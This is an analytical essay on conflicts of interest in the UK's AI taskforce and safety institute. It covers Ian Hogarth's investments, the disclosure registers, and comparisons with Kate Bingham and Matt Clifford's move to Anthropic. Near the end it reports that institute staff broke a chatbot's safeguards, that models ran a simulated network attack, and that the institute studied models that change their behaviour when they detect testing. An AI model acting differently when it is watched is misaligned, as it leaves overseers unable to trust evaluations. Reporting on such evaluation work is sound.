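The government has not committed to publishing every direct appointee's interests. When an MP asked in December 2025 whether it would ensure this, the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds replied that individual ministries were responsible for publishing details of the appointments they made.

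### What is missing from the register

The register omits stake sizes, sale dates and buyers. It also doesn't name the holdings that DSIT judged to be out of scope, except Faculty and the companies of which Hogarth was a director.

The unnamed holdings are the most serious omission, because all the other safeguards depended on what officials counted as in scope. The register did not show that Hogarth had ever invested in Helsing, so someone who had not read his essay could not ask why officials had left it out. DSIT cannot have had a general policy against naming such holdings. According to Democracy for Sale, it published Clifford's direct shareholdings in 43 companies. DSIT's *Lord Willetts' declared outside interests* (2025) also names the shares owned by the chair of the UK Space Agency, including those in a company he wholly owns.

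The dates of the sales matter nearly as much, mainly because of the talks over access to Anthropic's models. Publishing them would also reveal very little about his wealth.

Some entries are hard to interpret. The UK government wrote "None declared" under previous employment and other outside roles, although its announcement had described him as the founder of Songkick and a visiting professor. DSIT probably asks only for roles that might cause a conflict. The entry for procurements is also "None declared", which could mean that none of his companies had sought a contract, or only that he had reported nothing under that heading.

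The register is also out of date, since DSIT last changed it in February 2025. Clifford's terms with the UK government required him to review his declaration every year and correct it immediately if anything changed. Hogarth may have done the same in private, but the public has no current list of his interests, even though he was still chair in late 2026.

### How good the reasons for waiting were

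Privacy is a good reason to withhold the value of someone's shares, but a weaker reason to withhold the names of the companies, especially when the owner has already published some of them. DSIT could also have disclosed values in broad bands, which would have distinguished trivial stakes from large ones without revealing their exact value.

The unfinished sales are a better excuse. A small company such as Lakera or Conjecture might have suffered if its customers learned that a well-known backer was selling and took this as a loss of confidence. DSIT could have reduced the risk by explaining that the government had required the sale. For Anthropic, secrecy achieved very little, since any potential buyer could already work out from the essay and the June announcement that Hogarth owned shares and had to sell them. The excuse also stopped applying to each holding once he had sold it.

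Munby's claim of commercial sensitivity may well have been true of parts of the agreement, such as prices or the companies' rules on selling shares, but it does not explain why she withheld all of it. When DSIT eventually published the main terms, they took up less than a page. It is difficult to see what commercial harm publishing those terms in June 2023 would have done.

Until October 2024 the public had to trust that Munby had identified the right companies and that Hogarth was doing what he had agreed to do. Both may have deserved that trust, but even careful officials miss things, and a published list lets outsiders catch some of their mistakes. Three months after DSIT published Clifford's register, Democracy for Sale noticed that it omitted his seat on the advisory board of an AI investment fund. Clifford had told DSIT about the role, but officials had left it out.

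DSIT could have published in two stages, naming the companies in scope and setting out the rules in June 2023, then reporting each sale once it was complete. If selling a small company's shares required more discretion, DSIT could have withheld that company's name for a few months. Under the Lords committee's six-month deadline, it would also have had to say in December 2023 whether Hogarth still owned any of the shares he had promised to sell.

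## How critics and supporters read the choice

Early reaction to Hogarth's appointment was mostly favourable. Criticism came mainly in September and October 2023, as the Bletchley summit approached, and much of it was about the taskforce as a whole rather than its chair. Some critics disliked seeing investors and former AI company staff scrutinise the industry. Others thought the taskforce focused too much on extreme risks, or that it drew on too narrow a range of people. Supporters thought Hogarth could bring AI expertise that the government lacked.

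### Money

The financial objection to Hogarth's appointment is that whoever leads the public scrutiny of an industry should have nothing to gain from the results. Hogarth had invested in companies that the taskforce would examine, so on this view ministers should have chosen someone else.

The fullest public version of the conflict-of-interest argument was an investigation The Citizens published in late October 2023. It called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest to Big Tech and government", but focused on four people other than Hogarth. Paul Christiano, an adviser, had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and The Citizens could not establish whether he still had a financial interest in the company. Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, ran a research institute in Montreal that had received $10 million from Google since 2016. David Krueger, a researcher, had received about $2.3 million from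 funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, part of which prioritises catastrophic risk from AI. The founders of DeepMind were among the investors in the company of the fourth person, Matt Clifford.

These ties differ a lot in strength. Shares in OpenAI would have given Christiano a personal stake in the company's success. A grant to a research institute gives its director some reason to please the donor, but Bengio had publicly called for a pause that would have applied to Google too. The Citizens identified no taskforce decision that these ties had changed.

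A Byline Times article based on the investigation mentioned Hogarth only near the end. It quoted the government's statement about his conflicts of interest and then asked, "What about the rest of the group?" Part of the complaint was that his colleagues had not visibly received the same treatment.

Members of the House of Lords applied the argument to Hogarth himself, but drew a milder conclusion. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Baroness Stowell told him that conflicts were inevitable when the government brought in someone from industry, and that this was a reasonable problem that "just needs to be managed". In its February 2024 report, the committee warned that a perception of conflicts of interest was undermining confidence, according to Computer Weekly. The committee asked for more openness but did not ask for a different chair.

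The main reply to the argument is that Hogarth agreed to sell his shares in the companies most affected by the taskforce, at prices that left him no profit from anything that happened after he took office. In a 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, he said that selling his Anthropic stake "wasn't a trivial decision at all", because he had a mortgage. The personal cost suggests that he took the problem seriously. More importantly, the completed sale removed his financial reason to favour the company.

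His essay also makes it harder to believe that he took the post to help his investments, since he had called for strict regulation of an industry in which he owned shares. But regulation can help established companies by keeping out new ones. At the Lords hearing, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, said that large technology companies were interested in keeping AI systems closed, so that only the developer controls them, and he saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Anthropic, whose models are closed, would have had fewer competitors if the government had made it difficult to release open models, which anyone can download and alter.

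Hogarth had invested in both Anthropic and Stability AI, but he criticised the approach of each in his evidence to the peers, which does not fit a simple account of self-interest. Some of his evidence would have suited Anthropic. He said that a closed system gives a government something closer to an off switch, while nobody can recall an open model once it is released. But he also complained that companies with closed models do not reveal their training data, and he asked whether the government should feed sensitive data about taxpayers into systems run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. With Stability AI's head of public policy on the same panel, he said that the company's open releases served a business strategy and were "not altruistic".

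The objection to Hogarth's financial interests is stronger for the job he kept than for the shares he sold. As a partner at Plural, he was still an active investor and could profit from companies that used AI but that officials had placed outside the taskforce's scope.

### His views on extreme risk

Some critics would have objected to Hogarth even if he had never owned shares. A chair influences what a new body works on, and Hogarth had just warned in a national newspaper that AI might destroy humanity. In their view, ministers committed the taskforce to focusing on extreme risks by choosing him, and drew attention away from the harms AI was already causing.

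Laurie Clarke's September 2023 article for Politico, *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, described the taskforce's move from sovereign capability to safety. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Clarke that the attention to extreme risk was a distraction. The government denied this. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, which cites Clarke's article, makes a similar complaint about 2023 in general, arguing that existential fears often overshadowed the harms that come from corporate control of AI.

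The order of events is better evidence than the government's denial, and it shows that Hogarth's appointment did not start the move towards safety. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman report based on dozens of interviews, traced the alarm in Whitehall to the months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Geoffrey Hinton warned a Cabinet Office minister that superintelligence carried huge risks. Henry de Zoete, then a Downing Street adviser, learned that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had told the White House they did not fully understand their own models, and he arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Sam Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's voice.

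By June, when Sunak announced the summit, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The statement on the risk of extinction from AI had just come out, and the government had not yet named Hogarth as chair.

Given the timing, the essay may have contributed to the taskforce's change of emphasis, along with the pause letter and the extinction statement. Ministers launched the taskforce in late April with a mainly industrial purpose, even though Downing Street had already heard some of the warnings. The emphasis changed between then and mid-June, soon after the essay appeared. There is no public evidence of how much the essay mattered to ministers.

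Dunn's account also supports a different and perhaps better argument for the critics. The people who alarmed Downing Street included executives of the companies the taskforce would later test. If the industry did capture the government's agenda, it began doing so before Hogarth arrived, and ministers would have faced the same problem with another chair.

Even so, the industry did not all want the same thing. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained about the focus on safety, saying, "You're putting people off AI." The Citizens' report suggests that technology companies gain from talk of an apocalypse because it distracts people from their failings and helps them shut out competitors. Clegg's complaint fits badly with that theory, though the account rests on one person's memory of a conversation. Meta released open models, so restrictions on such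 models could have hurt it.

More plausibly, ministers chose someone who already shared their new concerns, and he then reinforced them. Hogarth took his opinions into office. When a peer asked whether AI was overhyped or underhyped, he said underhyped. He also repeated the essay's account of a race to build superintelligent AI, with much the same figures for computing power and investment.

But the work he planned was more modest than the essay. He told TIME in 2023 that the taskforce would prioritise near-term risks, such as software that helps people write code but could also help them carry out cyber-attacks. He also worried that AI would make it easier to design dangerous pathogens. A few days after the interview appeared, he told the peers that the taskforce was starting with national security while building capacity in other areas, which he called "a sequencing challenge".

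Some supporters who wrote about AI risk online welcomed Hogarth because they believed the taskforce was really aimed at preventing human extinction. The critics read the appointment in much the same way but were unhappy about it. Hogarth's published priorities suggest that both groups overestimated how closely the taskforce would follow the essay.

The charge of distraction can apply even when the focus is not on extinction. A government laboratory that studies cyber-attacks and pathogens may still neglect biased or unreliable systems, or the use of artists' work without permission. The Lords committee made a similar criticism in February 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, it thought the government had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reported the committee as saying that the debate had narrowed to catastrophic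 risk, which it considered unlikely within three years, at the expense of issues such as copyright and reliability.

According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, the committee called fears about human existence exaggerated but said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and it recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. That is tougher than the voluntary testing Hogarth's taskforce could offer.

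Holyrood also reported that the peers wanted the government to publish its measures on conflicts of interest, partly to remedy this narrowing of the taskforce's work. Publication would have helped people judge Hogarth's investments, but it could not have broadened the work, since a chair with no shares might have held the same opinions about AI.

### The people the taskforce left out

In the Politico article, Aitken also objected that the taskforce's membership was narrow and left out civil society, as did Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology at University College London. The reasoning is that AI affects almost everyone, but people tend to notice the dangers closest to their own work, so a body made up of AI researchers, investors and security officials will overlook harms that a trade union, a charity or an ethicist would have spotted.

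Baroness Harding, who had run England's Covid test-and-trace service, put this argument to Hogarth at the hearing on 12 September. The taskforce's advisory board included the AI researchers Bengio and Christiano, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, but no ethicist and nobody from civil society.

Hogarth had just cited the Warnock report, which led to Britain's law on fertility treatment, as an example of what a government can do with its own expertise. Harding pointed out that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist. She also worried that he was building "a single-discipline task force" and could not see how AI researchers alone would devise good safeguards.

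Hogarth responded by asking for patience, saying he was only 11 weeks into the job and would announce more board members. He pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor whom the taskforce had brought onto the board to represent front-line medicine, where patients arrive having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. He disputed that the taskforce drew on only one discipline, since it was connecting AI researchers with the government's experts on cyber-attacks and biological weapons. He also said that building start-ups had taught him to focus, because "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing."

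His strongest answer is that the taskforce needed to focus, because a small team with seven weeks until the summit could not have studied every harm AI might cause. His answer about Stokes-Lampard is weaker. A doctor knows things about patients that a software engineer does not, but she was also a senior figure in her profession, and nobody had chosen her to speak for people whom AI might put out of work or treat unfairly. Adding two or three people to an advisory board to represent them would not have slowed the researchers much.

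Hogarth shares responsibility for this with the ministers who appointed him. He told the peers that his instructions were to build a research team quickly and help the government get to grips with safeguards. Someone given those instructions would naturally hire researchers first. But he said "we" had put the board together, so he probably had some say in who joined it.

Other objections to the taskforce would have applied under any chair. In June 2023, as the government's consultation on AI regulation was closing, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argued in *What's the rush* that money and practical power were moving outside the existing regulatory system. The government's white paper relied on existing regulators, but most of the new funding was going elsewhere. A more representative board would not have solved this, because understaffed regulators need money more than committee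 seats.

### What supporters saw in him

Hogarth's supporters thought he was a good choice because he understood AI, knew many of the people involved and had built organisations before. Few people disputed that private companies were building the most powerful AI models and that the government had hardly any staff who could examine them. Good researchers could earn far more in industry, so supporters reasoned that they would probably join the civil service only if they believed in the work and trusted the person leading it.

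Sunak called Hogarth "one of the leading figures in UK tech" in the UK government's announcement. Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, said that with him the taskforce would be "perfectly placed" to strengthen Britain's leadership in AI. Both could be expected to praise their own appointee. Clifford welcomed the choice, and effective altruists helped spread Hogarth's appeal for staff.

UKTN also reported approval from industry. James Clough, co-founder of the legal software company Robin AI, called Hogarth a "great choice for chair" who "deeply understands the underlying technology behind AI". He thought Hogarth's record as a founder and investor showed he could build organisations and spot talent. Plural has backed Robin AI, which UKTN did not mention. Clough may well have been sincere, and working with an investor is a good way to find out what he is like, but Clough was not neutral.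 Ben Brooks of Stability AI, who had welcomed the appointment before the peers, was not neutral either.

Ed Stacey of IQ Capital, another venture fund, was only "cautiously supportive". He feared that the taskforce would adopt an opaque certification system like the one for medicines, which would slow innovation, and he wanted it to develop ways to measure the models' safety. Hogarth had recommended something like drug approval in his essay, at least for narrowly useful AI. The taskforce and the institute tested models but had no power to approve them, as Stacey had preferred.

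The early recruiting is the best evidence for the supporters' case. Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that when he arrived at DSIT he found one person with a background in machine learning, who had left his doctorate to advise the technology secretary. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had ten people with what he called "real frontier expertise" and 50 years of experience between them. That averages only five years each, but the field was young and the team was a large improvement on one adviser.

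Hogarth gave different impressions of how hard it had been to hire researchers. He told TIME that neither his budget nor competition from large companies had been a barrier, because "a community of researchers" had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. He told the peers that these researchers were among the hardest people in the world to hire, and that private companies offered ten times as much. Both accounts could be true if there were enough committed people for a small first team but not for a much larger one.

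Lawrence was the most experienced critic of the competence argument. He supported the taskforce in principle and had urged the government to back ambitious AI projects from the top. But he felt "a little annoyed" to hear that the government lacked expertise, since he had been advising it for seven years. He said the taskforce's £100 million was spread over five years, while the main public funder of research spent about £7 billion a year. On those figures, the taskforce's annual funding equalled about 0.3% of that spending. He was uneasy that the taskforce received so much attention while existing AI programmes received so little.

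Lawrence also questioned the design. An organisation can put technical staff close to the people whose problems they are solving, as he had seen at Amazon, or gather them in a central group. A central group absorbs new expertise quickly but struggles to spread it to the rest of the organisation. He wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, given that the Pentagon was leading a similar effort in the United States.

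Lawrence's argument weakens part of the case for Hogarth, though it was not really an attack on him and Lawrence did not suggest another chair. If Britain already had academics who understood the technology, ministers had more candidates than the supporters implied. But the academics Lawrence had in mind did not necessarily know how to test the newest commercial models for dangerous abilities, and Hogarth's contacts were more useful for that job.

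### Critics who wanted opposite things

Andrea Miotti of Conjecture told Politico that safety advocates were too close to the AI laboratories, and called this the "real regulatory capture story". Aitken and The Citizens also complained about undue influence on the taskforce, but they thought talk of extreme risk was helping the companies, whereas Conjecture thought the companies were endangering humanity and wanted the government to restrain them.

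In its *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, Conjecture hoped that AI work would move from private firms to a highly secure facility with multinational backing and supervision. This proposal closely resembles the "Island" in Hogarth's essay. Conjecture also wanted the taskforce to act as the leading authority on AI risk, free to advise the public and other governments. Critics who complained of distraction would have been even unhappier if the taskforce had adopted all of these proposals.

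Hogarth had invested in Conjecture, but Miotti of Conjecture made one of the sharper criticisms, while Stability AI's representative praised the new arrangements. This is some evidence that Hogarth's investments do not explain the reactions to the taskforce. Miotti's remark was about safety advocates in general, so it does not show what he thought of Hogarth as chair.

Effective altruists also found some of the criticism unfair. A forum post, *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, strongly disagreed with two press articles and asked how people working on existential safety could improve their reputation. It was responding in part to the claim that effective altruists believe developers should pursue superintelligent AI at all costs. Hogarth's essay had called for nearly the opposite. The post also asked whether the taskforce should work on existential risk directly or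 reduce nearer risks first and expect progress on existential risk to follow.

### How people have judged the institute since

Later assessments of the institute are mostly good. TIME reported in January 2025 that it had won the industry's respect, and Dunn wrote in April 2026 that it was "still regarded as a global leader in the field". According to The Indian Express, its work was becoming a model for other governments. Australia, Canada, Japan and several other countries had formed similar institutes, and the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that partly resembled the British approach. The institute had far more money than its American counterpart, which was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

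According to the same report, the staff broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. They have also studied whether models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Some staff turned down pay packages worth millions to join, but recruiting is still difficult because most salaries are capped at £145,000.

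This record supports the people who said in 2023 that Hogarth could help the government acquire expertise. He recruited the first researchers, and an institute with a good reputation grew out of that team. But he deserves only part of the credit. The institute's directors have managed it from day to day, and by 2025 his post officially took up ten days a year. The government also gave the institute far more money than other countries gave theirs, and that funding might have attracted good researchers under a different chair.

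Lawrence's warning also proved partly right. Dunn reported that several government bodies, including the institute, were competing for influence over AI, and that none of them had clear authority over it or could tell another department what to do. The institute became good at understanding models but gained little control over how the rest of government, or the industry, used them. Hogarth could not have given himself that authority, so this is a criticism of ministers more than of him.

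Those who worried about neglected harms have less reason to be satisfied. The institute has concentrated on cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. Its work on manipulation goes beyond national security in the narrow sense, and one of its studies found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. But copyright and unfair treatment by automated systems are not among its main subjects. Some people who welcomed Hogarth in 2023 had feared that a Labour government would turn the taskforce towards such everyday concerns. Labour instead reappointed him and renamed the institute to emphasise security.

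Good work by the institute cannot settle whether ministers should have accepted a chair with Hogarth's investments. When ministers decided in June 2023, they knew about his shares but not how the taskforce would turn out, and a risky choice can end well. The objection to his interests was also partly about public confidence, which they could damage even if he never favoured anyone.

The institute's results provide some evidence against favouritism. Its researchers found major safety gaps in models including Anthropic's Claude, so they evidently did not spare a company its chair had once backed. But the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot check whether it has been as hard on Anthropic as on Anthropic's rivals.

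## Two other investors in public posts: Kate Bingham and Matt Clifford

The government modelled Hogarth's taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which another venture investor, Kate Bingham, had chaired in 2020. Matt Clifford, Hogarth's vice-chair, also invested in start-ups. When Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI in 2025, DSIT gave him longer and mostly stricter terms than any it has published for Hogarth. In September 2026 Clifford took a job at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency. Five days after the news came out, he announced that he would leave the agency.

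### Bingham and the Vaccine Taskforce

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, chose Bingham in May 2020 without an open competition. She was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, a venture firm that backs young companies developing drugs and medical devices. Her experience was relevant because biotech investors spend much of their time judging which unproven treatments are likely to work. She reported directly to the prime minister, as Hogarth later did, and worked unpaid for about six months. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister, so critics complained that the government was recruiting from a small circle.

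Bingham's potential conflict came mainly from her fund. Someone who buys vaccines for a government learns which technologies its scientists think are promising, and a life-sciences investor could use that knowledge for years. But the Vaccine Taskforce bought largely from big companies such as Pfizer and AstraZeneca, whereas venture funds usually invest in much smaller ones. Hogarth's position was more awkward because he personally owned shares in Anthropic.

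The press criticised Bingham over sharing information and spending. In November 2020 The Sunday Times reported that she had told an online conference for American investors about vaccines Britain was considering, and that her taskforce had spent £670,000 on public relations consultants. The government replied that her talk had relied mainly on public information. Neither criticism was about steering contracts to her own fund.

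Britain gave its first Covid-19 vaccination outside a clinical trial on 8 December 2020, less than seven months after Bingham's appointment. That month the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that the government had contracts for up to 267 million doses of five vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. Bingham left at the end of the year.

The courts later considered some of the jobs that ministers had filled without competition during the pandemic, but did not rule on Bingham's. In February 2022 the High Court found that the health secretary had broken the public sector equality duty when deciding how to fill two posts. This duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. The posts had gone to Baroness Harding, who became interim head of a new public health body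 and later questioned Hogarth in the Lords, and Mike Coupe, a former supermarket executive who became director of testing.

The health secretary lacked evidence that he had considered equality before using a quick, closed process, but the judges did not hold that ministers must advertise every such job. The judgment therefore leaves open whether Bingham's appointment was lawful. It does suggest that if ministers had needed to defend Hogarth's appointment in court, they might have had to show that they had thought about whom a closed search would leave out.

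The AI taskforce could copy Bingham's reporting line and her freedom from Whitehall routine, but its task was less clear than hers. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, quoted James Phillips arguing that everyone in 2020 had known the goal was to roll out a vaccine. Governments in 2023 did not agree on whether AI was a big risk, let alone whether to regulate it.

This difference affects how easy it is to detect a biased chair. If Bingham had backed a poor vaccine because she liked the company, clinical trials would probably have exposed the mistake. There was no comparable check on Hogarth. If he had steered researchers away from a company's weakest point, they would never have run the tests that could reveal it. An AI taskforce therefore needed tighter rules on conflicts of interest than a vaccine taskforce, even though ministers had borrowed the model partly for its speed.

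The contrast is only partial, because Bingham's team had to order vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and a trial cannot show whether the government overpaid for a successful one. It also helped that her job lasted only six months, a tolerable time for an investor to be careful about what she says to her partners.

### What Clifford owned

In the summer of 2024, Clifford led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. On 13 January 2025 he began a one-year appointment as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, but he left that July. According to DSIT, he was also chief executive of Entrepreneur First, a venture business he had co-founded, and sat on the investment advisory committee of another venture firm.

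Clifford's investments overlapped with Hogarth's. He had shares in Helsing, which DSIT left out of Hogarth's register, and in Phasecraft, which Hogarth chaired. Clifford was vice-chair of the institute Hogarth chaired, and he had also put money into Hogarth's fund at Plural, so he stood to gain if it did well.

Clifford declared this interest, and an ordinary investor in a fund has no say in what it buys. It is unclear when he invested, so he may not have had money in Plural when ministers chose Hogarth. But the investment made him poorly placed to judge whether Hogarth was keeping his work at Plural separate from his work at the institute. Someone with no money in the fund would have been a better person for colleagues to approach with a concern.

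### The terms of his advisory post

DSIT's terms for Clifford covered any company with a significant part of its business in AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, digital skills, or computing and digital infrastructure. The test for Hogarth was much narrower. A start-up selling a chatbot to banks would have been in scope for Clifford but probably not for Hogarth.

Clifford did not have to sell all his holdings in this wide field. While he was adviser, however, he could not make new investments in such companies or take part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in them, and he needed the permanent secretary's written agreement to change the size of his own holdings.

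The freeze also covered funds in which Clifford was a passive minority investor, if his share of any single company in the fund was worth more than about £2,500. For example, if he had £100,000 in a fund and one company made up 5% of its value, his indirect interest in that company would be £5,000, so he could not add to his stake in the fund or reduce it. If no company made up more than 2%, his largest indirect interest would be at most £2,000 and he could do either. DSIT has published no such threshold for the passive-investor exception in Hogarth's terms.

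A freeze stops an adviser from trading on what he learns, but he can still profit from shares he already owns. If Clifford had advised ministers to spend more on computing, his stake in a computing company might have risen in value. The terms dealt with this partly by requiring him to withdraw from discussions of matters in which he had a financial interest. That rule works for a decision about one company, but it is harder to apply when his whole job was to give general advice on AI and he had shares in dozens of technology companies.

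If the permanent secretary let him sell a holding, they would also decide whether he could keep any gain made since the day before his appointment began. Hogarth's fixed June 2023 price left officials no such choice. A fixed rule is easier for the public to trust because nobody has to wonder why officials treated one case more generously than another. Discretion is fairer when a gain clearly has nothing to do with government policy, but officials would often find that hard to establish.

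DSIT required Clifford to make reasonable efforts to sell his Faculty shares as soon as he could, at a capped price, leaving no discretion over any gain. DSIT had recorded the sale of his whole stake by 24 February 2025, six weeks after he started.

Clifford also had to stand aside from every public sector procurement decision, whether or not he had an interest in a bidder. Hogarth's rule applied only to companies in which he had a financial interest. The blanket rule is simpler to follow and to check. It was little burden to Clifford, because a policy adviser does not usually choose suppliers, but it would have been more of one for the chair of a body with £100 million to spend.

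Under the terms for Entrepreneur First, Clifford had to stay out of its investment decisions and could not advise the portfolio companies that fell within the scope of the terms. Entrepreneur First could not invest in any such company that he had advised or coached since taking the post. These restrictions lasted until ten weeks after he left, unless the permanent secretary confirmed that Clifford knew nothing confidential of commercial value about the relevant part of the industry.

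This was better than Hogarth's arrangement with Plural, although ten weeks is short compared with the nine months that had passed in Michelle Donelan's case.

Clifford's disclosure terms were also better than Hogarth's. Clifford agreed in advance that DSIT could release information about his potential conflicts under the Freedom of Information Act, and DSIT published the conditions within six weeks of his start date. Officials had called Hogarth's agreement too commercially sensitive to publish, but by 2025 they were willing to disclose more about Clifford, who had declared far more investments.

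DSIT wrote most of these terms for an investor. They covered shares, funds and coaching in detail, but a job at an AI company much less fully. While he was adviser, Clifford needed the permanent secretary's agreement to take any new job. Once he left, the terms required only a conversation about whether he held confidential information and how it might affect his future investments. He joined Anthropic more than a year after leaving, when even the ten-week restriction had long expired, and the trouble came from the public post he still held.

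### Anthropic hires the chair of ARIA

Clifford had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) since July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. The agency funds research in search of scientific and technological breakthroughs. It had £800 million in government backing, according to *Legal establishment of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (Shapps, 2023). When DSIT drew up Clifford's advisory terms in 2025, it did not expect his ARIA post to conflict with them, but asked him to tell the permanent secretary if it did.

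Anthropic announced on 2 September 2026 that it had hired Clifford as managing director of international affairs. The Stack reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of about 70 people. He planned to remain chair of ARIA. In a post about the move, he said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish to have a say in them.

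The two jobs overlapped. ARIA funded AI research, so its chair could learn about promising work before it was public. The agency also had a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, according to The Next Web, which cited Sifted. Anthropic was paying Clifford to maintain its relations with governments while the British government employed him to oversee one of its agencies.

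Anthropic and ARIA said they had dealt with this. ARIA's spokesperson said the ministry had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed "robust mitigations", including that Clifford would step back from ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic said he had no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled those discussions with outside lawyers, behind what Anthropic called an ethical wall, a barrier that keeps information from people with a conflict of interest.

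An ethical wall is a reasonable way to protect a contract negotiation, but it is less useful for a chair's broader work, such as questioning the chief executive or deciding which fields of research matter most. If ARIA had considered spending more on AI systems that could compete with Anthropic's, Clifford would presumably have had to recuse himself. Because ARIA funds a great deal of AI research, this might have happened fairly often.

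MPs objected almost at once. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the overlap a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September. She described Clifford's new post as a global lobbying role and pointed out that much of the research ARIA funded was related to AI or made possible by it. She asked what assessment officials had made before agreeing that he could remain ARIA's chair.

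Clifford announced on 7 September that he would step down as Aria chair. He said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and he agreed. Onwurah thought he had made the right decision but said important questions remained.

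It is unclear how freely Clifford made the decision. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while he presented it as his own choice. Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had insisted that the two roles would not conflict (Figueiredo, 2026), and this timing suggests that the criticism mattered. But no minister is known to have told him to go, and he may have decided for himself that the controversy was not worth having. According to The Next Web, nobody had alleged that he did anything improper.

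Some critics would have objected even if Clifford had left ARIA on the day he joined Anthropic. Tom Brake of Unlock Democracy, a campaign group, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a private company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. This worry is fair because Clifford had written the government's AI plan, but it is weaker than it would have been in 2025, since ministers and policies had changed after he stopped advising on AI. Resigning from ARIA did not remove the worry, because he still had the knowledge.

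His connection with the institute also needs clarifying. In February 2025 DSIT listed his place on the institute's advisory board as ongoing and called him its vice-chair. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so an Anthropic executive could hardly have kept that post. Neither Onwurah's letter nor the government's reply covers his position there. He may well have left before Anthropic approached him.

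### The government's reply to Parliament

The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered Onwurah for the government on 18 September. His letter showed that the decision to let Clifford stay had not been hurried (McDonald, 2026). Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, more than a month before the public did. They assessed whether they could manage the conflict of interest and agreed measures in August with the ministry's interim permanent secretary. Clifford was to stand aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and there were safeguards against the company gaining from what he learned at ARIA.

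The government had recently broken up DSIT and moved responsibility for ARIA to a new ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers, MPs were still asking in a letter of 22 July which teams, budgets and liabilities the new ministry had inherited. The reorganisation may have made it harder for officials to draw on DSIT's experience with Hogarth and Clifford, but McDonald did not offer it as an excuse.

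Clifford could also have left ARIA without a resignation when his first full term ended. He said in his resignation post that he had completed that term the month before, so officials were agreeing the measures at about the time it ended. If ministers had already promised him a second term, they would have had to reopen that decision, but they knew about the Anthropic job by the end of July.

The interim permanent secretary agreed further conditions for the two months until Clifford's departure. Clifford had to stay out of discussions as well as decisions that could influence the AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company. Clifford was not to use his position to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile, and he had to raise any public position the company took that might conflict with his duties at ARIA.

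The agency also had to report to the ministry every two weeks on any use of these measures. This was better than just relying on a chair to recuse himself, because officials could see how often he did so and ask questions if the number looked too low. However, the reports went only to the ministry, and McDonald did not promise to publish them. DSIT has disclosed no such reporting for Hogarth.

The ban on partnerships put some of the burden of Clifford's conflict of interest on the agency. If Anthropic had offered ARIA's researchers something useful that autumn, the agency would have had to refuse or wait. That is acceptable for two months, but a permanent ban would have kept a public research funder from dealing with one of the world's leading AI companies so that the funder's chair could work for the company. McDonald did not mention the licence that ARIA already had with Anthropic.

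McDonald answered some of Onwurah's questions better than others. He gave the dates, named the official responsible and listed the new measures in full. In Hogarth's case, the public took at least sixteen months to learn the equivalent details, if it learned them at all. But McDonald described the August assessment only in outline, and he did not answer Onwurah's most general question, whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to be managed by recusal. An answer would have been useful beyond this case, since ministers will probably want to appoint other people from an industry where conflicts are common.

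He did say he was confident in the current measures and had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the new ministry's handling of conflicts. If the August arrangements were as robust as ARIA's spokesperson said, it is not obvious why a departing chair needed stricter ones. Perhaps officials thought public suspicion had itself increased the risk, or perhaps they had underestimated the problem in August.

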